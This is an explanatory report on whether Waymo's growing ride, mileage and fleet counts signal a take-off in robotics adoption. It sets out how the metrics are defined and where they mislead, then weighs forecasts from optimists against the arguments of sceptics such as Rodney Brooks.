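# Robotaxi rides and robot deployments as signs of robotics adoption

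## What the counts of rides, miles, vehicles and robots measure

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers for hire and drives itself within a set area. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the United States. Its main American rivals are Tesla and Amazon's Zoox. Robotaxis belong to the wider class of mobile robots, which move through their surroundings. Other examples are the carriers that shift shelves around a warehouse, delivery robots on a pavement, and walking humanoids. Factory arms that stay in one spot are not mobile robots.

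Robotaxi and robot companies publish counts of what they have done or sold, and these counts have grown fast. Waymo (2026) reported that its yearly rides more than tripled in 2025, to 15 million. Some readers take such growth as a leading indicator of a take-off in robotics. A leading indicator is a figure that changes before the thing it is used to predict, as building permits rise before houses go up. A take-off is the point at which adoption passes from slow growth to sustained fast growth on a scale that matters to its market. Other readers reply that anything that starts small can easily grow by a large percentage. Both sides rely on the same few counts, which differ a good deal in who publishes them and what they exclude.

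### What "driverless" requires

A driverless ride is one with no human driver or safety attendant in the car. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first decides whether and where a company's cars may drive themselves on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates taxis and similar services, then licenses the company to carry passengers. According to the CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a company may hold a permit for "drivered" service, with a safety driver aboard, or for "driverless" service without one.

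Neither permit rules out remote assistance. According to the investment research firm Sacra's *Waymo* profile, Waymo's staff can suggest a manoeuvre to a car that has stopped or is unsure how to proceed, but the car keeps control of the driving. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides. "Driverless" therefore describes who sits in the car, not how many people the service employs.

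### Paid rides

A paid ride is a completed trip for which the company charged a fare. Waymo publishes this count when it chooses, as a rounded weekly rate. In February 2026 it gave more than 400,000 rides a week. In March it announced 500,000 paid rides a week, as InsideEVs reported in *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. The rounding makes these figures imprecise. Sacra puts Waymo at 450,000 paid rides a week in December 2025, which is consistent with the company's "more than 400,000" two months later. The wording also varies between "rides", "paid rides" and "fully autonomous rides", and Waymo does not publish how these counts relate to one another.

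California provides a regular outside check. Companies that carry passengers in self-driving cars there must file operating reports with the CPUC within a month or so of the end of each quarter, so reports for July to September are due on 1 November. A company still running an unpaid pilot files the full report if it carries out more than 300 passenger trips in a quarter, and a shorter one otherwise. The filings give the total number of trips in each month, which is far more detail than press releases provide, but they cover only one state. Monthly figures compiled by the data site Platform Aeronaut add up to about 10.5 million California trips in 2025, or some 70 percent of the 15 million rides that Waymo reported nationwide.

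A few traps await anyone who sets these filings beside Waymo's announcements:

- A trip need not be a paid ride. The trip-level files have a field for whether the passenger paid, and Robotaxi Tracker's *Waymo 2025 deployment data* shows that Waymo charged for about 96 percent of its California trips in 2025.
- A request is not a trip. Each request has its own row in the files even if no car came. Riders made 3.9 million requests in the last quarter of 2025, and Waymo fulfilled 95.5 percent of them.
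- Months differ in length. California trips fell from 1.32 million in January 2026 to 1.22 million in February, which looks like a drop of 8 percent. Per day, they rose by about 2 percent. Hubbard's conversion of September 2026 handles this properly: 1,528,823 rides in 30 days is about 51,000 a day, or 357,000 a week.
- Quarters differ too. The CPUC moved to calendar quarters at the end of 2024, and the filing for that transition covers four months, September to December.

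Companies have also had to correct their filings. According to the notes on the California Public Utilities Commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page, Waymo revised two 2022 reports upward because it had left out trips by members of the public riding as guests of its employees. It had earlier corrected the mileage in its pilot reports, which had included cars that only employees could hail and cars being tested. The services were small then and so were the errors in absolute terms, but long growth curves start from this period.

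### Vehicle miles and miles with a passenger

Vehicle miles are all the miles a fleet drives. Waymo announces a running total, which was more than 220 million fully autonomous miles in August 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026). A running total can only go up, so it is a poor way to spot a change of pace. The California DMV collects mileage for each vehicle, monthly for test vehicles and quarterly for commercial ones, using its *Vehicle Miles Traveled Reporting Template*.

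The California Public Utilities Commission's scheme is more informative because it splits the miles by what the car was doing. An appendix to the commission's rules defines three periods, listed here with Waymo's California figures for June 2026, as Platform Aeronaut compiled them. The true totals may be slightly higher because some parts of the filings are confidential.

| Period | What the car is doing | Miles, June 2026 | Miles per completed trip |
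|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driving with no ride assigned, waiting for a request | 2.39 million | 1.8 |
| 2 | Driving to a pick-up after accepting a request | 1.39 million | 1.0 |
| 3 | Carrying passengers from pick-up to drop-off | 5.24 million | 3.9 |

Empty miles are the sum of the first two periods. Abdelhalim, in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, found that they made up nearly half of Waymo's miles in California up to the end of 2025. A parked car adds no miles to Period 1, so the CPUC also collects waiting time, the hours between the end of one passenger trip and the start of the next. Waiting time was about 17 minutes per trip in June 2026.

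Miles with a passenger aboard (Period 3) are easy to confuse with passenger miles, which multiply the distance by the number of people in the car. A five-mile ride with three people counts as five Period 3 miles and fifteen passenger miles. Our World in Data's widely circulated chart, *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California's driverless taxis* (2025), shows passenger miles. The figures for June 2026 are 5.2 million Period 3 miles and 8.0 million passenger miles.

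Passenger miles depend on how a company counts passengers, and Waymo's method seems to have changed in April 2026. Waymo reported 1.26 passengers per trip in California in March and 1.56 in April, and the figure stayed near that level in May and June. Passenger miles rose 29 percent in April, while trips rose 4 percent. A new way of counting passengers is the likelier cause, because the number of people travelling together does not usually change this much in a month, and the jump falls exactly between two quarterly filings.

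### Fleet size and cities served

Fleet size is the number of vehicles an operator has. Waymo does not publish exact figures. In September 2026 Bloomberg compiled a city-by-city list from figures the company provided, mostly minimums such as "more than 900", and Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, added them up to at least 3,800 cars. By early November the total was about 4,000, according to Sacra, whose profile still gives "approximately 2,500 vehicles" further down the same page. Dividing new ride counts by an old fleet figure like this overstates rides per vehicle. The CPUC filings don't give a full count either, because Waymo claims confidentiality for most vehicle identification numbers. Platform Aeronaut could find only 87 for the first quarter of 2026, a tiny part of the fleet. Fleet size also includes cars being repaired or charged, so it exceeds the number carrying people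 on a given day.

The count of cities served is the least precise of these measures. In the same week of September, Herger counted 13 metropolitan areas in the text, 14 in the list and 15 with San José counted separately. InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*, from November, gives 15 cities in one paragraph and "over two dozen" in another. Tampa, with a few dozen cars, adds as much to the count as San Francisco, with more than 1,200. A city also counts from the day the first members of the public can ride, even if most cannot. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that when Waymo opened Denver, San Diego and Tampa, it let people in gradually from a sign-up list of tens of thousands.

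A count of cities can also miss growth. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that, in one week of October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to five areas it already served, which left the number of cities unchanged. Area can overstate service, because a company may have permission to operate in places it doesn't serve. After the CPUC allowed Waymo to operate in 18 California counties, the area in Waymo's filings grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298. Hubbard points out that the trips in each tract are confidential, so nobody outside the company can tell how many tracts have had a ride.

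### Robots shipped and robots in use

Less public data is available for other robots. "Robots shipped" is the number of machines that makers sent to customers in a period, usually a year. Individual makers sometimes announce their own totals, and the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, publishes yearly figures. These counts include machines that go to laboratories, trials or storerooms as well as those that go straight to work. "Robots in use" is the number of machines at work at one moment. Few people count these directly, so a figure for a whole industry is generally an estimate, made by subtracting the machines that have presumably worn out from past shipments. Large users sometimes publish the size of their own fleets.

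Both measures of robot deployment correspond to fleet size for robotaxis. There is usually no public count of the robots' work comparable to the count of robotaxi rides. Public ride counts make robotaxis unusually easy to study, which is one reason they attract so much attention as an indicator of robotics adoption.

### How rides and vehicles fit together

The main measures are tied by simple arithmetic:

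weekly rides = vehicles × rides per vehicle per day × 7

Rides can grow because the operator has more cars, because each car does more trips, or both. In the spring of 2026, Waymo provided 500,000 paid rides a week with about 3,000 vehicles, or about 24 rides per vehicle per day (500,000 ÷ (3,000 × 7)). The same number of rides spread over its autumn fleet of about 4,000 would be about 18 per vehicle per day.

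On its face each car had lost a quarter of its work in half a year. The inference does not hold, because the two inputs are of different ages. Waymo still described its volume as more than 500,000 rides a week in June, when, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*, it was also aiming to pass one million by the end of the year, and InsideEVs was still using the same figure in November. "More than 500,000" is a floor that the company has not updated since the spring, while the fleet figure is current. So 18 is a lower bound. Had the cars kept up their 24 rides a day, the weekly total would have been about 670,000. (The million would take 6,000 cars at that pace, or 36 rides a day from each of the 4,000.)

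The California filings narrow this down a little. In September Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state, where it had at least 2,100 cars, nearly all in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas. That is at most 24 rides per car per day. If the national total was only the published minimum of 500,000 rides a week, the 1,700 or so cars in other states gave 143,000 of them, or 12 per car per day. Cars in newer cities probably do give fewer rides each, but the national total may also have been above 500,000.

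The same arithmetic gives a badly wrong total if the rides and the cars come from different places. Herger took 1.4 million rides a month, which is about the total in the filings for all of California, including Los Angeles, and attributed them to the 1,200 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area. Scaling up from there gave around 4 million rides a month for the whole country. If the rides are spread over both the Bay Area and Los Angeles fleets, the same method gives about 2.5 million a month, or a little under 600,000 a week.

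### The free Ojai rides

In June 2026 Waymo began to carry passengers in the Ojai, a van with a body by the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr and Waymo's own sensors and computers. Rides in it were free in California because the CPUC had not yet authorised fares for the new vehicle, newmobility.news reported. Passengers assigned one of Waymo's Jaguars, which still made up most of the fleet, paid as usual, according to Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026).

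The gap arose because the state issues permits in two stages. The DMV had cleared the Ojai for the road in November 2025, and Waymo applied to the CPUC in January. In May the commission's staff asked for more detail on how Waymo keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars and how it handles emergencies. According to Infobae, the question about emergencies referred to a San Francisco power cut the previous December that had left more than 60 Waymo cars stuck in traffic. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), the commission's letter to the company, gave approval on 14 August and allowed fares from that day. Riders may not have begun paying then, because a Waymo spokesman had told reporters in July that the company would also wait until it was satisfied with its trials among selected riders.

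For at least two months, a trip across Los Angeles in Waymo's Ojai counted as a driverless ride and added to vehicle miles, but it did not count as a paid ride. The same trip became a paid ride once Waymo began charging fares, so the paid-ride count would rise at that point even if the trips themselves had not changed.

Free Ojai rides probably made up a small share of the total at first. They are most likely in Waymo's separate pilot filing for April to June 2026, because the pilot programme covers service without fares. That filing has about 112,000 rows, compared with 4.2 million California trips in the quarter, so the free rides are unlikely to have exceeded 3 percent of the total. But the Ojai only started in June, and the share may have been larger over the summer.

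Long growth curves of Waymo's paid rides overstate how fast ridership first grew in San Francisco. Waymo acknowledged in a 2025 filing that it had given members of the public free driverless rides for nearly a year before it got its California permit to charge for them in August 2023. The count of paid rides therefore started from zero even though the service already worked and had regular users.

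## The case for reading ride growth as a take-off

People who see a take-off in Waymo's figures look mainly at the weekly paid rides that the company announces every few months. The journalist Lee (2024) took this view in *Waymo is growing exponentially*, on the day Waymo reached 100,000 rides a week, and thought the company's remaining difficulties lay more in economics and logistics than in technology. Waymo agrees, and wrote in *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), which announced $16 billion of new investment: "We are no longer proving a concept; we are scaling a commercial reality."

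The case for a take-off depends on why rides are growing as well as how fast. If riders take up the service wherever it opens, more miles make the cars safer, and larger orders make them cheaper, then growth leads to more growth, and the ride count should keep multiplying until it nears the size of the market. Without those causes, even a fiftyfold rise in under three years could be a novelty in a few sunny cities. Electricity, the car and the smartphone all followed an S-curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off. On this reading, Waymo is at the start of the steep part.

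### The milestones and their doubling times

Doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. It makes growth comparable across announcements made at irregular intervals. Waymo, for example, went from 10,000 to 50,000 rides a week in nine months, which is about 2.3 doublings, or a doubling time of 3.9 months.

| Announced | Paid rides a week | Months since previous figure | Doubling time (months) |
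|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 10,000 | – | – |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 9 | 3.9 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| October 2024 | 150,000 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| February 2025 | 200,000 | 4.0 | 9.6 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| February 2026 | over 400,000 | 9.3 | 14 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | about 1.5 | about 5 |

Over the whole period the count doubled every five and a half months on average. Doubling times calculated from one announcement to the next are much less reliable, because the announcements are irregular and rounded. In the last two rows, for example, the doubling time by March is five months if measured from Waymo's February figure, but about twenty months if measured from the 450,000 that a leaked investor letter gave for December 2025.

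The starting date is also uncertain. *Automated Ride Hailing* (Young, Duvall and Lott, 2025), a presentation from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, dates the 10,000 rides a week to May 2023, three months earlier than most accounts. That would lengthen the first doubling time from 3.9 months to 5.2.

Comparisons over about a year are steadier. Weekly rides rose fivefold between May 2024 and April 2025, then doubled between April 2025 and March 2026, so the doubling time rose from about five months to about eleven. Much of the case for a take-off depends on how its supporters explain that slowdown.

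### The Human Progress projection

The boldest extrapolation comes from Human Progress, a website of the libertarian Cato Institute that collects evidence of long-run improvement in living standards. Human Progress first estimates the size of the market from the world's car fleet of about 1.4 billion. If each car makes 1.9 trips a day, as American cars do, that is 18.6 billion rides a week, or perhaps 20 billion with commercial trips. Human Progress then assumes that Waymo meets its target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026, and applies two growth rates to that million.

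| End of year | Rides a week, growing fivefold a year | Rides a week, doubling each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 2027 | 5 million | 2 million |
| 2029 | 125 million | 8 million |
| 2031 | 3.1 billion | 32 million |
| 2038 | (past the ceiling) | 4.1 billion |

Even with fivefold yearly growth, robotaxis would provide less than 1 percent of the world's car rides until after 2029, which is why Human Progress does not expect mass adoption this decade. Two years later their share would reach about 16 percent, and a year or two after that they would provide most car rides. If rides only double each year, robotaxis would reach that point in about 2038. The article concludes that "driving has one to two decades left as an ordinary part of life."

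The result hardly depends on the starting figure. If Waymo ended 2026 with only 500,000 rides a week, the doubling path would slip by one year and the fivefold path by about five months. The choice of growth rate moves the date by about seven years. (Treating Waymo as the world's only robotaxi company also makes both paths a little late, since Chinese firms run large fleets too.)

Waymo's rides grew fivefold in the year to April 2025 and doubled in the year after. Human Progress attributes the slowdown to a limited supply of vehicles, not to waning demand. If so, the fivefold rate is closer to what riders would support, and growth should pick up when more cars arrive. Waymo planned to add a Hyundai model in addition to the Ojai. The article's only support for the supply explanation is that it is widely held. Without that explanation, the fivefold path is an extrapolation from a rate that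 had already ended.

### Why supporters expect growth to continue

Rider demand is the best supported of the causes. Waymo's product chief reported a waiting list of more than 150,000 people in Los Angeles alone when the whole company was giving 100,000 rides a week (Mathews, 2024, *Alphabet's robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone*). In February 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said, "Consumers are adopting it, the safety case is being made" (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*).

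Total rides can grow simply because services open in new cities, so growth in the older cities is a better test of a take-off. The Wall Street Journal argued on this basis in June 2025 that robotaxis had reached a tipping point, according to Slashdot's summary, *Waymo Set To Double To 20 Million Rides* (2025). Waymo's paid rides in California had grown by about 2 percent in both January and February, then by 27 percent in March. The Journal considered this the first time that growth had stalled for months and then sharply recovered.

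Part of that pattern arises because February is a short month. Rides per day rose by about 13 percent in February and 15 percent in March, so the recovery began a month earlier and was less abrupt than it appears in the monthly totals. This slightly strengthens the case for a take-off, since two strong months in a row are better evidence than one.

A sceptical member of a forecasting panel noted in 2025 that Waymo's rides cost 30 to 40 percent more than those of Uber and Lyft, and gave this as a reason to expect slow growth. But riders' willingness to pay this premium and wait for a car also suggests that the company could sell more rides if it had more cars.

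**Safety.** Waymo reports 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million driverless miles. Supporters expect a feedback loop, in which more rides bring more data, the data make the cars safer, and a better record wins over regulators and riders. The 90 percent figure is evidence that the cars are safe, but not that they became safer as the miles grew, because it compares Waymo with human drivers over the whole period. More miles also make safety easier to measure. Serious crashes are rare, so a company needs tens of millions of miles before anyone can measure its rate with confidence. Young and colleagues report that Waymo had driven 1 million driverless miles by January 2023 and 100 million by July 2025, so the evidence that could persuade a cautious city barely existed three years ago.

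**Cost.** Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) breaks down how a robotaxi mile in the United States might get cheaper:

- The vehicle's loss of value falls from about 35 cents a mile in 2025 to about 14 cents in 2035.
- One remote worker supervises 26 cars instead of 6.
- Insurance premiums fall.
- The total drops below $1 a mile for a company that builds and runs its own fleet.

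Conventional ride-hailing costs passengers more than $2 a mile, and owning a car costs between 77 cents and $1. Robotaxis at $1 a mile could therefore undercut human drivers and begin to compete with private cars. But these are the bank's projections, and they partly assume the growth they are meant to support, because cars and supervision become cheap only if fleets grow large.

The bank also disagrees with Human Progress about how big the market can get. Its base case for 2035 has about 3 million self-driving vehicles among 300 million on American roads, with little effect on car ownership. The technology that makes robotaxi rides cheap would also make private self-driving cars affordable, and many people may prefer to own one. The evidence on riders and safety supports a take-off in ride-hailing far better than it supports the much larger claim that human driving will end.

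### Fleet forecasts

Several banks and consultancies expect fast growth. Goldman Sachs puts the world's commercial robotaxi fleet at some 7,000 cars in 2025, and forecasts roughly a million by 2030 and six times that number five years later. The fleet would double every eight months for the first five years and every 23 months for the next five, a slowdown that roughly matches the upper part of an S-curve. At 24 rides per car per day, Waymo's rate in spring 2026, 6 million cars would give about a billion rides a week. That is twice the number on the yearly-doubling path at the end of 2035, and about 5 percent of the world's car rides.

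Others are more cautious. Analysts at the bank Macquarie expect more than 500,000 robotaxis in 2030 and more than 3 million in 2035, according to Gasgoo's *Macquarie*. *Here at last*, by the consultancy BCG, gives a range of 700,000 to 3 million for 2035. Even 700,000 would be a hundred times the 2025 fleet, which would have to double every 18 months for ten years to reach it. So these firms expect lasting growth, though their forecasts of its size differ widely.

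That agreement deserves limited weight, because the forecasts have changed so much between editions that they reflect recent news at least as much as they predict what comes next. Goldman Sachs analysts acknowledged in *Partially autonomous cars forecast to comprise 10 percent of new vehicle sales* that fully automated cars were taking longer than they had anticipated, but by April 2026 they had raised their estimate of American robotaxi revenue in 2030 from $7 billion to $19 billion. Experts surveyed for McKinsey's *Where to next?* pushed back their timelines for most uses of self-driving by one to two years compared with 2023, and expected large-scale robotaxi service around the world in 2030.

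The question analysts ask has changed more firmly. In Goldman Sachs' *Autonomous vehicle market forecast to grow ridesharing presence*, the bank's analyst advised investors to focus on the pace of growth "rather than if the technology works."

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to collect dated, checkable predictions about AI. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked 339 experts, along with members of the public and "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, what share of American ride-hailing trips self-driving cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. They told respondents that the share was about 0.27 percent at the end of 2024.

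The last two columns below convert the 2030 answers into rides. They use the panel's estimate of 13.6 million American ride-hailing trips a day and start from Waymo's 500,000 rides a week in March 2026.

| Median forecast | 2027 | 2030 | Rides a week needed by end of 2030 | Doubling time needed (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7% | 20% | 19 million | 11 |
| Public | 5% | 12% | 11 million | 13 |
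| Superforecasters | 2% | 8% | 8 million | 15 |

The experts' 20 percent forecast requires only that rides keep doubling every eleven months, as they did in the year to March 2026. Their 7 percent forecast for 2027 is much harder to reach. It implies 6.7 million rides a week by the end of that year, so Waymo would need to return to its 2024 pace of doubling every five or six months, though rides from Tesla and other operators would reduce the growth it needs somewhat. The superforecasters' 2 percent forecast for 2027 requires about the current pace. The experts seem to have expected an early burst and then a slowdown, but the slowdown came first.

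The experts' answers varied widely. The middle half gave median forecasts between 10 and 40 percent for 2030, and the typical expert saw a one-in-four chance that the share would exceed 35 percent.

Dan Mayland, a participant and superforecaster who co-authored the LEAP report, explained his method in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He looked at how earlier technologies had spread, judged that robotaxis were probably at the beginning of the steep part of the S-curve, and assumed that rides would double each year. Doubling 0.27 percent three times gives his 2027 forecast of 2.2 percent, and doubling it six times gives his 2030 forecast of 17.3 percent.

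The panel's organisers labelled the starting figure as the share in the last quarter of 2024 but calculated it from the 250,000 rides a week that Waymo announced in April 2025. At the end of October 2024 Waymo was giving 150,000 rides a week, so the share then was closer to 0.16 percent. Counting the doublings from April 2025 lowers Mayland's 2030 figure to about 14 percent, which is still well above the superforecasters' median.

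Mayland also named the method's weak point: "a year of flat growth makes a big difference." One flat year removes one doubling, which cuts 17.3 percent to 8.6 percent.

Another panellist extrapolated cars instead of rides. Waymo had about 1,500 cars in 2025 and planned to have 3,500 in 2026, which would multiply its fleet by about 2.3 in a year. At that rate, it would have 104,000 cars by the end of 2030. If each car kept giving about 24 rides a day, that would be 2.5 million rides a day, or 18 percent of the American total. The fleet has kept up with this forecast so far, reaching about 4,000 cars by early November 2026.

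### Why an early signal would be useful

Some people who study AI's effects on the economy care about robotaxis as a sign of how soon AI can automate physical work. AI has mostly changed work done on screens, and Human Progress calls self-driving probably the first mass application of AI in the physical world. Most LEAP participants expected blue-collar jobs to resist automation longest, because robots struggle with dexterous work in unpredictable surroundings. City streets are also unpredictable, though driving demands little dexterity. If robotaxis spread quickly, at least one large category of physical work can be automated earlier than many expected.

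The effects of robotics could extend far beyond transport. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, for example, have described an "industrial explosion" in which robots build the factories that build more robots. Several years' notice of such a change would be useful, but national statistics on jobs and productivity are unlikely to provide it, because four thousand cars are far too few to show up in them. Weekly ride counts are available now, and a fiftyfold rise in them is easy to see.

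## The case that growth from a small base shows little

Sceptics mostly accept Waymo's ride counts but object to reading much into percentage growth from such a small base. A company that goes from 10 self-driving cars to 1,000 has grown a hundredfold but still has a tiny fleet.

### From 10 cars to 1,000

Waymo's fleet grew from about 600 vehicles in 2020 to 2,000 in August 2025. The United States has about 280 million registered vehicles, so Waymo's share rose from 0.0002 percent to 0.0007 percent. Some people who follow AI forecasts concluded in late 2025 that self-driving cars were about as widely deployed as they had been five years earlier. They saw essentially no chance that self-driving cars would make up even 1 percent of American vehicles within the next five years.

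Waymo has since doubled its fleet to about 4,000, or one vehicle in 70,000, and the forecast still looks safe. One percent would be 2.8 million vehicles, which is nine and a half doublings away and would take until about 2038 at the pace of the past fifteen months. Optimists largely accept the forecast, and Goldman Sachs's base case reaches 1 percent only in 2035. A share below 1 percent in 2030 would therefore not be evidence against the view that adoption is taking off.

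Vehicle counts also understate how much a taxi service is used, because a robotaxi that gives 24 rides a day makes as many trips as a dozen private cars. Nor does fleet size show changes in use. Waymo's weekly paid rides grew 25-fold in the twenty months to April 2025, within the five years in which sceptics saw almost no change.

### Engineers per car

A fleet's small size matters less if the operator can keep multiplying it, and some sceptics doubt that Waymo can. They estimate that it has one engineer for every one or two cars, and say these engineers solve problems street by street. If a branch sticks out into a lane, someone must adjust the map or the software, or trim the branch. If they are right, a hundred times as many cars would need roughly a hundred times as many engineers.

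The evidence for this claim is thin. Its proponents give an unsourced figure of about 1,500 engineers and concede that part of their picture is closer to rumour than knowledge. Their most concrete example is eight years old and concerns a rival, Cruise, which announced its closure in December 2024. The journalist Amir Efrati reported in 2018 that Cruise employees had trimmed a bush before a demonstration so that the car would not swerve around it.

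Waymo (2026) describes a process that depends less on engineers. An automated reviewer, the Waymo Critic, looks for bad driving in the millions of miles the cars cover each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles, so Waymo's engineers can "focus on the most complex edge cases." This is the company's own account, and it leaves open whether the number of complex cases grows with each new city. But the fleet has doubled since the sceptics made their estimate. To keep the same ratio of engineers to cars, Waymo would have had to hire about 1,500 more engineers in fifteen months, and nobody making the argument has shown that it did.

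Engineers are easy to confuse with the remote staff who help cars on the road, but there is better data on the remote staff. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, said in a 2025 interview that robotaxis had not really removed the person: "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them." That was a fair criticism of Cruise, whose staff had to intervene every 2.5 to 5 miles in 2023, according to the New York Times. Hubbard's count of Waymo's remote-assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026 works out to about one every 200 miles, though the two companies may not have counted the same kinds of help.

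If each stop took five minutes, those stops would occupy about six people around the clock, for a Californian fleet of at least 2,100 cars. Waymo must employ many more than six to cover busy hours, but the total is not evidence of a hidden driver for every car. Sceptics can still point out that the number of stops per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, so the need for help grew as fast as the driving.

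### What share of which market

Waymo's share depends heavily on the choice of market. The table compares its latest figures with totals for five markets, from narrowest to widest.

| Compared with | Size | Waymo | Waymo's share | Date of Waymo's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Lyft and Waymo trips in California | 27–28 million a month | 1.53 million | 5.4–5.8% | September 2026 |
| Ride-hailing trips in the US | 95 million a week | over 500,000 | over 0.5% | March 2026, not updated since |
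| Car rides in the US | 3.7 billion a week | over 500,000 | over 0.013% | March 2026, not updated since |
| Miles driven in the US | 3.34 trillion a year | about 190 million | about 0.006% | July–September 2026 |
| Registered vehicles in the US | 280 million | about 4,000 | 0.0014% | November 2026 |

The Californian share is the largest, but the total behind it is the least well supported. Donnelly (2025), in *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California*, put Uber and Lyft at 300 to 320 million trips a year in the state and credited the figure to the CPUC. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Communications and Conveyance* (2025), the chair of a state legislative committee said that the two companies provide 99 percent of trips by app-based ride-hailing firms, so the total leaves out few of those trips. The total is hard to check because much of the companies'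 trip data stayed confidential until a ruling in August 2025, as Kjos explains in *The CPUC Adopts Final Decision Mandating Transparency for Transportation Companies*.

The table assumes that Uber and Lyft have stayed level since Donnelly wrote. If they had grown by 10 percent, Waymo's share would be about 5 percent. It would also be about 5 percent for the whole third quarter, since September was a record month after a weak summer. Waymo's share must be higher in the areas it serves, because the state total includes many places it doesn't serve.

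The next two rows use estimates from earlier in the debate, the expert panel's 13.6 million American ride-hailing trips a day and 1.9 trips a day for each registered vehicle. Based on Human Progress's total of 18.6 billion car rides a week worldwide, Waymo's share of rides is about 0.003 percent.

Americans drove 3.34 trillion miles in the year to June 2026, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends*, somewhat more than the 3.2 trillion a year often cited in this debate. Waymo reports quarterly miles only for California, where it drove 33.3 million from July to September. If California still accounts for about 70 percent of its driving, Waymo drives about 190 million miles a year nationally, or roughly 0.006 percent of the American total. Its cars are empty for nearly half of those miles, so its share of driving with somebody aboard is smaller still. Americans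 drive as far in about 35 minutes as Waymo's driverless cars had driven in total up to August 2026.

The first two rows are the fair test of whether robotaxis are taking off in ride-hailing. More than 5 percent of trips in California, the most populous state, is no longer a negligible share, though half a percent nationally arguably is. The bottom three rows are the right starting point for forecasts that human driving will end.

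California also shows the small-base effect. Waymo's monthly rides there grew by about 182 percent in the year to September 2025 and by 50 percent in the year to September 2026. Part of that drop comes from the larger base. Waymo added about 645,000 monthly rides in the first year, and adding the same number in the second would have meant growth of only about 63 percent. It added about 510,000, so growth slowed in absolute terms too. That slowdown may have temporary or local causes, such as a halt to freeway driving and the transfer of cars to other states.

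### Whether a small share limits what comes next

The usual reply is that every widespread technology began with a small share. Donnelly gives California's modest percentage, then calls it "only a matter of time" before self-driving cars replace traditional ride-hailing, and perhaps car ownership. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* is more careful, reporting that driverless taxis provide only a fraction of the state's taxi trips but "are expanding quickly."

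The reply is logically sound, because a small share today does not limit the share in ten years. If Waymo's miles doubled every eleven months, as its rides did in the year to March 2026, it would drive about 11 percent of today's American miles by 2036. If they grew from the same starting share by 50 percent a year, as its Californian rides did in the year to September 2026, it would drive about 0.3 percent.

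But technologies that stayed small also began small, so a small start is no reason to expect success. Electric cars are a cautionary example from the same industry. They reached a record 10.5 percent of American car sales in the third quarter of 2025, when buyers rushed to use a federal subsidy before it ended, but made up less than 8.5 percent for the whole year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who reports these figures, predicted in 2018 that the share would not reach 30 percent before 2027, and recalls that his pessimism offended some people. Robotaxis don't depend on a subsidy to riders, but they do depend on investors willing to pay for the fleets.

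### Brooks on the decades that deployment takes

Brooks has spent his career turning robots into products, and one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He thinks that people misjudge new technology because they mix up processes that run at very different speeds. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, separates them:

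- A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration.
- Hype can spread within months.
- Moving from a well-engineered product to mass adoption typically takes twenty years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
- Reshaping an economy takes more than fifty years of continuous deployment at scale. His examples include home electrification, commercial aviation and container shipping.

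Self-driving cars are Brooks's main example of slow hardware. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. When he took a Waymo in San Francisco in 2026, it dropped him at the wrong place after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. He grants that Waymo clearly leads the American market, "but the scale is tiny compared to the number of cars in San Francisco." If anything, the scale is smaller than he suggests, since the roughly 4,000 licensed vehicles he gives Waymo in the city is about the size of its whole national fleet. The list that Herger added up has about 1,200 in the Bay Area.

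In another essay, *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks describes a technique he contributed to 40 years ago. Drones and mobile robots now rely on it, but it took 30 years to start becoming practical.

In 2018 he also predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In July 2026 he judged that he had been right, and relaxed his definition to include services like Waymo's, in which remote staff can send a car instructions. He expected Waymo to go from five major cities in 2025 to ten in 2026, and did not think it could grow fivefold the year after. Waymo grew faster than he expected and was in 13 metropolitan areas in September by the lowest count, but it would still have to nearly quadruple that number in 2027 to prove him wrong.

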